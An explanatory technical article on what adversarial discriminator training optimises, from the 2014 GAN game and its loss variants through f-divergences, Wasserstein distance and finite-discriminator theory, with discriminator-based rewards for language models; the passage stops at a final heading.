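# What adversarial discriminator training optimises in generative models

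## How does a discriminator train a generator?

Adversarial training builds a generative model, meaning a program that produces new images, sounds or text resembling a collection of existing ones. It uses two neural networks, a generator that produces the outputs and a discriminator that estimates the probability that an item came from the existing collection, called the reference data, and not from the generator. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's ability to tell the two sources apart and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator assigns its outputs a higher probability. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), where they compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. Researchers call the resulting models generative adversarial networks, or GANs.

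Any collection of examples can serve as reference data. Goodfellow and colleagues used small images of handwritten digits, faces and everyday objects. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used answers from GPT-5-Chat, a commercial language model. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used human-repaired computer programs and human-written stories.

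Researchers train a generator with a second network, the discriminator, mostly because nobody can write down a formula for "looks like a photograph". Comparing each output with one correct target goes wrong when many different outputs would be acceptable. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2016) gives the example of a network trained to predict the next frame in a video of a moving head. When the loss was the squared difference from the true frame, the network produced an average of the many possible next frames, with blurred eyes and almost no ears. Adding a discriminator's score to the loss gave a sharp picture.

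### One round of training

The generator G starts from noise, a list of random numbers z, and turns it into an output G(z), say a picture of a face. A different z gives a different face. The discriminator D takes a picture x and returns a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is reference data. In the 2014 algorithm a round goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of noise lists and run the generator on them. Draw an equally large batch of reference pictures.
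2. Label the reference pictures 1 and the generated ones 0. Compute the discriminator's gradient (how much its error would change for a small change in each of its parameters) and move the parameters one small step so that its outputs come closer to the labels. The generator stays fixed.
3. Draw fresh noise, generate new pictures and score them with the discriminator. Move the generator's parameters one small step so that the scores rise. Now the discriminator stays fixed.

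Then the round starts again. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for several discriminator steps per generator step but used one, the option that needs the least computing. Training the discriminator to completion in every round would have taken far too much computing, and on a finite set of reference pictures the discriminator would have overfitted. It still has to keep training, because its judgements become outdated as the generator changes.

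A single formula, the value function, describes both updates:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over reference examples x in the first term and over noise z in the second, and logarithms are natural. The discriminator's step raises V and the generator's step lowers it. The first term is 0 if the discriminator gives every reference example a score of 1, and it falls without limit as those scores approach 0. The second term is 0 if every generated output scores 0, and it falls without limit as those scores approach 1. A discriminator that returns 0.5 for everything gets V = −1.39. One that gives 0.9 to every reference example and 0.1 to every generated output gets −0.21, and V cannot exceed 0. Apart from its sign and a constant factor, V is the cross-entropy loss that engineers use for any two-class classifier.

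The reference data appear only in the first term and the generator only in the second, so the generator's update never uses the reference data directly. As Goodfellow points out, the generator learns about the reference data only through the discriminator, so any difference between generated and reference data that the discriminator misses has no effect on the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with a perfect discriminator, lowering V means minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

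### Why the original generator loss stalls

The value function, as written, trains the generator to minimise log(1 − D(G(z))). This works badly early in training, when the generator's outputs are obvious fakes and the discriminator scores them near 0.

The last layer of the discriminator computes a raw score s, which can be any real number, and converts it to a value between 0 and 1 with the function D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The generator improves an output by raising s, so its training signal depends on how strongly its loss, log(1 − D), responds to s. The slope of the loss with respect to D is −1/(1 − D), and the slope of D with respect to s is D(1 − D), so the slope of the loss with respect to s is their product, −D. The size of this slope is 0.5 for an output with D = 0.5 and 0.01 for an output with D = 0.01. The loss is said to saturate because the worse output gets a signal fifty times weaker,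 when it should get a stronger one.

The 2014 paper also gives a fix, which is to have the generator maximise log D(G(z)), or equivalently minimise −log D(G(z)). For this loss, the same multiplication gives −(1 − D).

| Score of the generated output, D(G(z)) | Pull under the original loss, log(1 − D) | Pull under the non-saturating loss, −log D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
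| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

At a score of 0.01, the pull is 99 times stronger than with the previous loss, and it fades only once the output already passes for reference data. The change takes little code. The program computes the discriminator's ordinary classification loss on generated pictures but labels them 1 instead of the true 0. Weber (2021), in *The Hidden Tasks of Generative Adversarial Networks*, calls these labels "dishonest". Both losses pull any single output in the same direction, but they weight outputs differently.

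The non-saturating loss has little theoretical support. Goodfellow says its sole motivation was to give each network a strong gradient when it is losing. He also says that this loss makes the game no longer zero-sum, so a single value function can't describe it. The Jensen–Shannon proof concerns the original loss. Practitioners adopted the non-saturating loss anyway, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, still describes it as the version that implementations often use.

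### Two routes from the score to the generator

The generator's update, as described so far, relies on the assumption that a small change in the generator's parameters makes a small change in the output, which makes a small change in the score. This holds for pictures and sound because pixel brightness and air pressure vary continuously. Weber writes the dependence as a chain from noise to output to score to loss, so the gradient is a product of three factors: how the loss changes with the score, how the score changes with each pixel, and how each pixel changes with each parameter. The table above covers only the first factor.

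The middle factor carries most of the information. For every pixel of every generated picture, it gives the direction in which the score would rise and how fast. Weber proves that an ordinary generator step is equivalent to moving the picture's pixels slightly along the discriminator's gradient, then training the generator by least squares to produce the altered picture from the same noise. This holds for any choice of generator loss. The discriminator in effect supplies a new target for each output, so comparing it to police catching counterfeiters understates how much it helps the generator. Goodfellow himself remarks that one can just as well think of the discriminator as a teacher.

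However, a better target here means one with a higher score. Weber notes the known problem that changes too small for a person to notice can flip a classifier's decision. Following the gradient uphill guarantees a higher score, but the picture may not look any better.

Generating text breaks the chain of gradients from the discriminator to the generator. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, then one is drawn at random, and there are no intermediate tokens between one choice and another. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that if a discriminator's gradient called for a slight change to a word such as "cat", the dictionary would probably have no word that matched the change. Goodfellow's tutorial listed three ways around this problem: a reinforcement learning algorithm called REINFORCE, a smooth approximation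 to the random draw, and a generator that outputs continuous word representations to be decoded into words later.

SeqGAN treats the generator as a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a system that chooses actions. Each action is the choice of the next token. The policy writes a complete text, and the discriminator's probability that the text is real becomes the reward. A policy gradient update then makes the choices that led to high rewards more probable. This update uses only the value of the reward, so it doesn't require differentiating through the discriminator. Because SeqGAN's discriminator could judge only finished sequences, Yu and colleagues estimated the value of each intermediate token by completing the text from that point several times and averaging the scores. The rest of the training loop is the same as in the original 2014 GAN, with the generator and discriminator updated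 in turn.

Training with a reward gives the generator much less information than training with slopes from the discriminator. For a picture with ten thousand pixels, the generator receives ten thousand slopes, but for a text of any length it receives one reward, or a few estimates if the method adds them. The policy also has to generate a better text by chance before training can reinforce it, because a reward doesn't provide information about texts the policy never wrote.

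The recent language-model experiments also use the discriminator's output as a reward. Chi and colleagues train a smaller "student" model to imitate a "teacher", GPT-5-Chat, using only the teacher's text because they cannot see its internal probabilities. Their discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer, which gives a single score to a prompt and response together. It is a relativistic discriminator, meaning that it learns by comparing pairs of answers to the same prompt. Its loss is −log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer)), where σ is the same squeezing function as before, and this falls as the teacher's score rises relative to the student's. The student's reward is the score the discriminator gives its answer. Before adversarial training, the student goes through one pass of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to assign high probability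 to example answers token by token. The final results were worse without SFT, which Chi and colleagues attribute to the discriminator telling student from teacher too easily early on. Damani and colleagues stay closer to the 2014 method, with labels of 1 and 0, the cross-entropy loss and the discriminator's probability as a reward.

Both teams update the policy with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and scores each one. It then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The update makes outputs with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable, and GRPO limits how far one update can move the policy.

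Suppose four answers to a prompt score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7. Their mean is 0.3 and their standard deviation about 0.23, so the last answer gets +1.7 and the first −0.85. Scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.07 would give the same results (ignoring a tiny constant that guards against division by zero). GRPO thus largely removes the saturation problem, because the overall size of the differences within a group doesn't affect the result. However, if the discriminator gives all four answers the same score, the generator learns nothing from them.

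### What the label records

In step 2 of the loop, the program labels each item 1 if it came from the reference data and 0 if it came from the generator. This requires no judgment, because the program fetched the items itself. The label records only an item's source, so a blurred, badly framed photograph from the reference set gets a 1 and a flawless generated one gets a 0. According to Zhao, if a fair coin decides whether to draw an item from the reference data or the generator, an ideal discriminator's output is exactly the probability, given the item, that it came from the reference data.

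Two other sources of reward for language models use a different kind of label. A verifier is an external check of whether an output is correct, such as a set of unit tests, a proof checker or a known answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the result of this check as the reward. A preference model is a network trained on human comparisons to predict which output people would choose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls it a reward model and describes how developers optimise a language model against it.

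Training a generator with a discriminator, an automatic check or a preference model can use nearly the same methods. Chi and colleagues' discriminator uses the standard loss for preference models, and GRPO accepts scores from any source. The discriminator's reward reflects where the text came from, the check's reflects whether the text passes, and the preference model's reflects whether people liked it better.

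An answer's source can still carry information about its quality. If the reference answers are mostly right and the generator's are mostly wrong, correctness helps to tell them apart. A discriminator could in principle learn to detect it, but may not in practice. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in Python programs, with the discriminator's score as its only task reward. The model learned to make small edits, as human programmers do, but its fixes passed the tests no more often than before. They explain that the size of an edit is visible in the examples, whereas correctness is only implicit.

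## What would a perfect discriminator make the generator minimise?

Goodfellow and colleagues prove that a perfect discriminator makes the generator minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They first find the best discriminator for a fixed generator, then substitute it into the value function and examine what the generator can still change. The same short calculation also determines what the other common generator losses minimise.

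Let p_data(x) be the probability of an output x in the reference data and p_g(x) its probability under the generator. For discrete outputs such as text, averages are sums over the possible outputs. For continuous outputs such as pictures and sound, averages are integrals, and p_data and p_g are probability densities.

### The best possible discriminator

In this notation the value function is

V(D, G) = Σ [p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))]

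A discriminator with no limits on its form can give one output any score, whatever it gives the others, so V is largest when each term of the sum is largest. For a single output, the slope of the term with respect to D is p_data/D − p_g/(1 − D). Setting the slope to zero and solving for D gives

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

The slope is positive below this value and negative above it, so the maximum is at D*. Biau, Sangnier and colleagues (2018), in *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs*, proved that no other discriminator does as well, provided the generator gives every output some probability.

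Rearranging gives D*/(1 − D*) = p_data/p_g, the density ratio. A score of 0.8 therefore means that the output is four times as probable in the reference data as under the generator. Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, calls the optimal discriminator "a local density-ratio object". The score depends only on this ratio, so a true answer and a false one with the same ratio get the same score.

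### What remains for the generator

With D* in place, the value function becomes

V(D*, G) = Σ p_data log[p_data / (p_data + p_g)] + Σ p_g log[p_g / (p_data + p_g)]

Let m = (p_data + p_g)/2 be the equal mixture of the two distributions. Each denominator is then 2m, and taking the 2 out of each logarithm leaves −log 2 twice, or −log 4 in total, because each set of probabilities sums to 1. What remains is two KL divergences, where KL(a ‖ b) = Σ a log(a/b) is the average log ratio over samples from a:

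V(D*, G) = −log 4 + KL(p_data ‖ m) + KL(p_g ‖ m) = −log 4 + 2 JSD

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of those two KL terms. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal. The lowest possible value of the objective is therefore −log 4, about −1.39, and the generator reaches it only by reproducing the reference distribution exactly. The best discriminator then returns 0.5 for every input. Two distributions with no outputs in common have the maximum JSD, which is log 2, or about 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

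### A question with three answers

Suppose the reference data contain many people's answers to one question. Answer A is common but wrong, B is correct, and C is correct and better explained.

| Answer | Share of reference data | Share of generator's outputs | D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.385 |
| B (correct) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.667 |
| C (correct, better explained) | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

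The mixture m has probabilities 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05. KL(p_data ‖ m) is 0.053 and KL(p_g ‖ m) is 0.085, so the JSD, their average, is about 0.069 nats.

The wrong answer, A, scores lowest and the best answer scores highest, but A scores low only because the generator overproduces it. If the generator instead gave A 20% of the time and B 80%, A would score 0.714 and B 0.333, and training would make the generator wrong more often. A generator that always answered B would have a JSD of 0.274, four times that of the generator in the table, even though the table's generator is wrong 80% of the time.

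Answer C has the highest score, but this does not affect a policy-gradient update, because the generator never produces C. A language model rarely gives a text a probability of exactly zero, but a probability of one in a million has much the same effect in practice, because with eight samples per prompt, about one group in 125,000 would contain C.

With D as the reward and a freshly optimised discriminator in each round, probability moves from A to B until both score 0.474, which happens at 55.6% A and 44.4% B. Training stops there with a JSD of 0.036, although C would still score 1 if the generator ever produced it. Training could then continue to the true optimum, where the generator matches the reference shares and gives the wrong answer half the time.

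### What the proof assumes

The result holds only if the discriminator can be any function and reaches its optimum before every generator step, and if averages over the reference distribution are exact, which in effect requires unlimited data. To reach the minimum, the generator must also be able to produce any distribution.

Under these assumptions, Goodfellow and colleagues also proved convergence. For a fixed discriminator, V is linear in the generator's probabilities. The maximum of many linear functions is convex, so it has no local minimum that isn't also a global one, and small enough downhill steps lead to the reference distribution. This argument changes the probabilities directly, but real training updates a network's parameters, and the maximum is not convex in those parameters. In the 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge this and appeal to how well neural networks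 perform in practice.

Real generators usually cannot match the reference data exactly. Biau and colleagues call an exact match a very special case "of no interest", because the data in actual applications are too complex. They prove that a single best generator still exists if, among other conditions, the set of distributions the generator can produce is convex (any mixture of two of them is also in the set). The distributions that one neural network can produce generally do not form a convex set.

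Unlimited data matters just as much. Given only a finite set of photographs, an unrestricted discriminator could score those exact photographs 1 and everything else 0, and the ideal generator would reproduce the training set. Zhao notes that a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and a finite sample drawn from it have the maximum JSD, log 2, however representative the sample is. Real discriminators have limited size and cannot make such distinctions freely, which changes what they measure.

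### The generator's loss determines the divergence

The derivation above used the original loss, log(1 − D). Each of the other common losses corresponds to a different divergence, even with the same perfect discriminator.

The discriminator stays fixed during the generator's step, so each output x has a fixed reward R(x), and the generator increases the expected reward Σ p_g(x) R(x). Adding a little probability to x changes this sum at a rate of R(x) per unit of probability, and changes any given divergence at some rate too. If the two rates are equal and opposite for every output, the step is gradient descent on that divergence. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the step, because probability added to one output has to come from others.

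Differentiating 2 JSD with respect to p_g(x) gives log(p_g/m), plus a 1 and a −1 that cancel. Since p_g/m = 2(1 − D*), this equals log(1 − D*) + log 2, which is the original loss plus a constant. As a check, moving one percentage point from A to B in the table should lower 2 JSD by 0.0061, calculated from the fixed scores. The actual fall is 0.0059, slightly less because 2 JSD is a curved function of p_g.

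The reverse KL, KL(p_g ‖ p_data), has derivative log(p_g/p_data) + 1 with respect to p_g. The logarithm is minus the log-odds of D*, so a generator rewarded with log[D/(1 − D)] does gradient descent on the reverse KL. This reward is the network's raw score s before the sigmoid.

The non-saturating loss follows by subtraction, because −log D = −log(D/(1 − D)) − log(1 − D). A generator step on this loss therefore descends KL(p_g ‖ p_data) − 2 JSD, as Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) first proved in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. They wrote that the minus sign "seems like a fault in the update", because the −2 JSD term on its own pushes the two distributions apart. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (2020) resolved this worry by identifying the divergence as KL(m ‖ p_data), which it calls the softened reverse KL. Expanding the logarithms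 shows that KL(p_g ‖ p_data) − 2 JSD is twice this divergence, so it is never negative and is zero only when the generator matches the reference data.

Finally, suppose the reward is D itself, as in Damani and colleagues' experiments. The derivative of KL(p_data ‖ m) is −p_data/(p_data + p_g), which is −D*, so this reward descends KL(p_data ‖ m), one half of the Jensen–Shannon pair. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation then rescales the step for each prompt.)

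All these divergences are zero for the same generator, the one that matches the reference distribution. They differ in how heavily they penalise the faults of other generators. For example, two generators could fail on the three-answer question in different ways. One never produces C but gives A and B in the right proportions. The other gives all three in the right proportions, but a tenth of its outputs are nonsense that never occurs in the reference data.

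| Reward for an output | Divergence the step descends | Value when C is missing | Value with 10% nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 2 JSD | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| log D | KL(p_g ‖ p_data) − 2 JSD | 0.033 | infinite |
| log[D/(1 − D)] | KL(p_g ‖ p_data) | 0.105 | infinite |
| D | KL(p_data ‖ m) | 0.021 | 0.051 |
| D/(1 − D) | KL(p_data ‖ p_g) | infinite | 0.105 |

The bottom row is the forward KL, whose derivative is −p_data/p_g. It averages over the reference data, so a reference answer that the generator never gives makes it infinite. The reverse KL averages over the generator's outputs, so it becomes infinite if the generator produces even one kind of output that never occurs in the reference data. A missing answer adds nothing to the reverse KL directly, and the 0.105 comes only from the generator giving A and B slightly too often. The Jensen–Shannon divergence penalises the two faults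 alike, while using D as a reward penalises the nonsense about two and a half times as heavily as the missing answer.

Arjovsky and Bottou used the reverse KL in the non-saturating loss to explain why GANs produce good-looking pictures but leave out part of the data. A small experiment by Poole, Alemi and colleagues (2016), in *Improved generator objectives for GANs*, is consistent with their explanation of the missing data. They fitted a single bell curve to data with two humps of unequal height. The forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence gave a wide curve over both humps, while the reverse KL and the non-saturating loss gave a narrow one over the taller hump.

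The link to image quality is weaker. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed that a model's average log probability on real data and the visual quality of its samples are largely independent when the data have many dimensions. Poole and colleagues also found that the losses that most strongly encourage narrow fits did not produce especially good images.

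### A reward that points the wrong way

Turning a divergence into a reward is easy to get wrong. With r = p_data/p_g, the forward KL equals the average of r log r over the generator's outputs. This suggests using r log r as the loss for each output, which is the generator loss Poole and colleagues list for the forward KL.

In the three-answer example, r is 0.625 for A and 2 for B, so the loss would be −0.29 for A and 1.39 for B. The generator would move probability from B, the correct answer, to A, the wrong answer it already overproduces, and the forward KL would rise. The formula gives the right value for the divergence, but a fixed discriminator does not account for how r changes with p_g. The correct reward is r itself, as in the bottom row of the table.

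The same pattern appears in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) plots the reward of FAIRL, a method aimed at the forward KL, and reports that it "severely" punishes the policy where the expert has more probability than the policy does. That is what −r log r would do. The log-odds reward in the same comparison instead encourages the policy where the expert has more probability and discourages it where the expert has less.

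In the 2016 work, Poole and colleagues also trained image generators on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and saw more varied colours and subjects as the target moved towards the forward KL. But they held the discriminator fixed during each generator step, so those images do not show what descending the forward KL would produce.

### Why the game does not give maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood, the older way to fit a generative model, maximises the average of log p_g(x) over the reference data. Supervised fine-tuning is an example. Because the average of log p_data(x) does not depend on the generator, maximising likelihood is equivalent to minimising the forward KL.

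Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, asked whether a discriminator could supply the same gradient. A generator that learns from its own samples would need the reward p_data/p_g, which equals e^s for an optimal discriminator with raw score s. The original game supplies log(1 + e^s) instead, and Goodfellow concluded that no choice of discriminator makes the two match. The discriminator contains the information needed to compute the right reward, but using it means abandoning the game's loss.

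Using the density ratio as the reward also works badly, because the estimate has a very high variance. Suppose the generator gives C with probability 0.001, A with 0.8 and B with 0.199. The density ratio of C is then 100. The average reward is 1, but its variance is about 10, and 97% of that comes from C, which appears once in a thousand samples. The problem is far worse for an untrained generator, since almost everything it samples has a ratio near zero and the estimate depends on the rare output that happens to resemble the data. Using D as the reward avoids this because D never exceeds 1, but C then gets a reward of only 0.99 on the rare occasions when it appears.

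Ordinary maximum likelihood avoids this problem because it draws its examples from the reference data. C appears in one example out of ten, and each time the update raises its probability directly, whether or not the generator has ever produced it. This is an advantage over any reward computed on the generator's own samples. A generator that lacks C has infinite forward KL, but that doesn't help it learn C if the updates use only samples of A and B.

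The same classification game can produce maximum-likelihood learning. Goodfellow considered a discriminator built from a generative model, with D = p_model/(p_model + p_g), where p_g is a new copy of that model made before every step. Training this discriminator with the same value function gives exactly half the maximum-likelihood gradient. A GAN's gradient differs because its learning takes place in the network that produces the samples.

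Maximum likelihood has the opposite weakness to the reverse KL, because it penalises bad samples only lightly. A generator that produced nonsense 99 times out of 100, and perfect samples otherwise, would have a forward KL of only log 100, or 4.6 nats, regardless of image size. On the three-answer question, the maximum likelihood optimum gives the wrong answer half the time, as does the ideal GAN.

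### Choosing the divergence in advance

Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016) showed in *f-GAN* that the 2014 game belongs to a large family of games based on f-divergences. An f-divergence has the form Σ p_g f(p_data/p_g), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the forward KL, and f(u) = −log u gives the reverse KL.

Computing an f-divergence directly would require both probabilities, which nobody has for photographs. The way around this uses the fact that a convex function lies above all its tangent lines. For any slope t, f(u) ≥ t·u − f\*(t), where f\*(t) is the largest value that t·u − f(u) takes for any u. Putting the density ratio in for u, letting a network T choose the slope for each output, and averaging over the generator's outputs gives

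f-divergence ≥ E_data[T(x)] − E_g[f\*(T(x))]

Both averages on the right can be estimated from samples alone. Training T to raise the right-hand side tightens the bound, and the two sides are equal when T(x) is the slope of f at the density ratio. Setting T = log D, up to a constant, gives the original game.

For the forward KL, f\*(t) is e^(t−1) and the best T is 1 + log(p_data/p_g). The generator lowers the bound by raising the average of e^(T−1). At the best T, e^(T−1) is again the density ratio, which matches Goodfellow's calculation. Nowozin and colleagues also tried the counterpart of the non-saturating trick, in which the generator raises T itself, and found it useful for several divergences. But for the forward KL, this changes the reward to the log density ratio, so the generator's step descends the reverse KL instead.

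They tested the basic method by fitting one bell curve to a mixture of several, which it cannot match perfectly. Training centred the curve at 1.03 with the forward KL, 1.29 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and 1.56 with the reverse KL. Exact calculation gave 1.01, 1.31 and 1.58. Each trained curve also had the lowest value of the divergence it was trained on. The choice of divergence therefore changed the result when the generator was too simple for its data, and adversarial training came close to the exact solution, at least for a generator with two adjustable numbers.

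### Measuring distance instead of overlap

Every f-divergence depends only on density ratios. If the generator's outputs and the reference data don't overlap, every ratio is zero or infinite, so the divergence is the same however far apart they are.

Arjovsky and Bottou argued that this is normal for pictures. A generator that turns a hundred random numbers into thousands of pixels can reach only a thin sheet in the space of all pictures, and real photographs probably lie close to another thin sheet. Two such sheets almost never overlap on more than a negligible part. The JSD is then log 2 and both KL divergences are infinite, even if the sheets nearly touch. A perfect discriminator is also flat around almost every output, so its gradient doesn't show the generator how to change its outputs.

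They checked this on a convolutional GAN trained for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data. They then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator, which reached nearly perfect accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even though the samples after 25 passes were very good. As the discriminator improved, the gradient from the original loss shrank sharply. With the non-saturating loss, the gradient grew larger and noisier, and updating the generator with it made the samples visibly worse.

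Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, proposed a measure that still works when the two distributions don't overlap. If one distribution is pictured as a pile of earth, the Wasserstein distance, or earth-mover distance, is the least total work needed to reshape it into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves. In their example, the reference data lie evenly along a vertical line and the generator's outputs along a parallel line at a distance θ. The Wasserstein distance is θ, so it shrinks smoothly as the lines approach, while the JSD stays at log 2 until they coincide and then drops to zero.

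Searching over all ways of moving the earth is impractical, but an equivalent form brings back something like a discriminator:

W = max over f of E_data[f(x)] − E_g[f(x)]

Here f, called the critic, can return any number, but its values for two outputs can't differ by more than the distance between those outputs. Zhao works out a simple case in which the reference data are always 0 and the generator always returns some positive number t. The best critic is then f(x) = −x, and the gap between the averages is t. The critic's slope is the same however large t is, so the generator is pushed towards 0 equally strongly at any distance. Arjovsky and colleagues proved more generally that an optimal critic gives the exact gradient of the Wasserstein distance. Training the critic to its optimum therefore helps the generator, whereas an optimal discriminator would leave it with no gradient to follow.

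The theorem applies only if the critic obeys the slope limit everywhere. The first implementation kept every critic weight between −0.01 and 0.01, which its inventors called a "clearly terrible way" to impose the limit. Later versions penalised steep slopes at sampled points or constrained each layer, but they also enforce the limit only approximately. Zhao adds that the Wasserstein objective does not make the game convex or guarantee that the critic is the right one.

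It also requires someone to decide how far apart two outputs are. In the three-answer example, if every pair of answers is 1 apart, the distance between generator and reference data is 0.3, because 30% of the outputs have to move from A to B or C. If A and B differ in a single digit and are only 0.1 apart, the distance between generator and data falls to 0.12, because a wrong answer that looks almost like the right one now counts as almost right.

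In practice, training may not steadily minimise any of these divergences. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) reports that some GANs learned distributions when the divergence account predicts failure. Penalties on the discriminator's slope, which researchers had derived from that account, helped just as much in GANs where the account gives no reason to expect a benefit. The paper suggests viewing training as an approach to a Nash equilibrium, where neither network can do better by changing only its own parameters. In this view, training need not lower any particular divergence at each step.

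## What does a discriminator of limited size measure?

The proof that adversarial training minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence assumes that the discriminator can be any function and that reference data is unlimited. A real discriminator is a network with a fixed number of parameters, and learns from a finite set of examples. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) shows that under these conditions adversarial training minimises the neural net distance, the largest gap between two distributions that any network in a fixed class can detect. Samples give a reliable estimate of this distance, but it can be almost zero for two very different distributions.

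### Measuring with a limited set of discriminators

Arora and colleagues build the available discriminators into the definition. Let F be the set of them, and let φ be a concave function that turns a score into a payoff. The F-distance between two distributions μ and ν is

d(μ, ν) = max over D in F of {E_μ[φ(D(x))] + E_ν[φ(1 − D(x))]} − 2φ(1/2)

A discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every input gets a payoff of 2φ(1/2), so the distance is how far the best discriminator in F can exceed that payoff. If φ is the logarithm and F contains every function, the F-distance is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If φ(t) = t, the distance is the largest gap between average scores, E_μ[D(x)] − E_ν[D(x)], for any discriminator D in F. This is essentially the Wasserstein distance when F contains every function that obeys the slope limit, and the neural net distance when F contains the networks of one architecture.

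In the three-answer example, the reference data contain A (wrong) 50% of the time, B (correct) 40% and C (correct and better explained) 10%. Suppose A and C are long answers, B is short, and the discriminators in F can only measure length. Then 60% of the reference answers are long. A generator that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% also produces 60% long answers, so its F-distance from the reference data is zero. The discriminators therefore provide no training signal to change it, although it never gives C and is wrong more often than the reference data. An unrestricted discriminator would measure a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.037.

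### Why finite samples defeat the ideal measures

Training compares only samples, so Arora and colleagues say that a distance generalises if its value on samples is close to its value on the distributions they came from. Their Lemma 1 shows that the two ideal measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance, do not generalise. The lemma compares a bell curve in d dimensions, scaled so that a typical point lies at distance 1 from the centre, with a finite sample drawn from it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is at its maximum of log 2, as Zhao noted, and the Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1.

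The first part holds because a continuous distribution gives any finite list of points a probability of zero, so an unrestricted discriminator can separate the sample from the distribution perfectly. The second part holds because two random directions in high dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so two draws at distance 1 from the centre are about √2, or 1.41, apart. The probability that a fresh draw lands within 1.2 of a given sample point shrinks exponentially as d grows. Unless the sample is exponentially large, nearly all the probability mass has to move at least 1.2 to turn one distribution into the other, which makes the earth-mover distance large.

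As a result, a perfect generator scores badly, because two separate samples from the same bell curve also have a Jensen–Shannon divergence of log 2 and a Wasserstein distance of at least 1.1, even though the true distance is zero. A generator that has memorised its training set appears perfect because its outputs match the sample, but its true Wasserstein distance is above 1. Adding a little noise to the samples barely helps, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two samples of m points stays above log 2 − 1/m.

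### Why the neural net distance survives sampling

Theorem 3.1 gives the number of samples m that is enough for the neural net distance:

m ≥ c · p · Δ² · log(L · L_φ · p / ε) / ε²

Here p is the number of parameters in the discriminator, ε is the acceptable error, and c is a constant. The payoff φ must stay between −Δ and Δ. L limits how fast the scores change with the parameters, and L_φ limits how fast the payoff changes with the score. With this many samples from each distribution, the measured distance is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − e^(−p). The required number of samples grows slightly faster than the parameter count and roughly quadruples when ε is halved. The logarithm in the original game has no lower bound, so the theorem covers a bounded version, log(δ + (1 − δ)D), for some small δ.

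The proof starts with a single discriminator chosen in advance. The probability that its average payoff on m samples differs from its true average by more than ε falls exponentially with mε². But training picks the discriminator after looking at the samples, so the guarantee has to hold for all discriminators at once. Arora and colleagues therefore lay a fine grid over the parameter space. For a network with p parameters, the logarithm of the number of grid points is about p times a logarithmic factor, so once mε² exceeds that, the error is probably small at every grid point. Every other discriminator lies close to a grid point and gives nearly the same scores as the discriminator there. The network can therefore implement only a limited number of substantially different tests, and a large enough sample will probably give nearly the same results as the full distribution on all of them.

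If we ignore the constant and the logarithm, a discriminator with a million parameters needs 100 million examples for an error of 0.1, while CIFAR-10 has 60,000. Ji and Liang (2018), in *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance*, proved a tighter bound that depends on the size of the weights in each layer instead of the number of parameters. A large network with small weights can therefore need far fewer examples than its parameter count suggests. They also proved that the error of any method of estimating the distance from n samples shrinks no faster than 1/√n in the worst case. Calculating the distance directly on the samples achieves this rate.

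### A short list of outputs can pass

The same theorem also implies that a discriminator of limited size can fail to detect a generator's lack of variety. If a generator returns only m examples drawn from the reference distribution, each equally often, every discriminator in the class gives them an average payoff within ε of the full distribution's. It is enough for m to be about p/ε², times a logarithmic factor, even if the reference distribution has exponentially many kinds of output. Showing the discriminator more reference data doesn't help, because the limit comes from its number of parameters, p.

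The theorem proves that such a generator exists, but not that training finds it. Arora and a colleague later looked for short lists in trained GANs with a test based on the birthday paradox. For the million-parameter discriminator above, the list could have 100 million entries, which is short only compared with the number of possible photographs. Arora and colleagues add that if human vision works like a network of moderate size, a small neural net distance could make pictures look real to people even if the generator hasn't learned the distribution.

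### Do Wasserstein GANs compute the Wasserstein distance?

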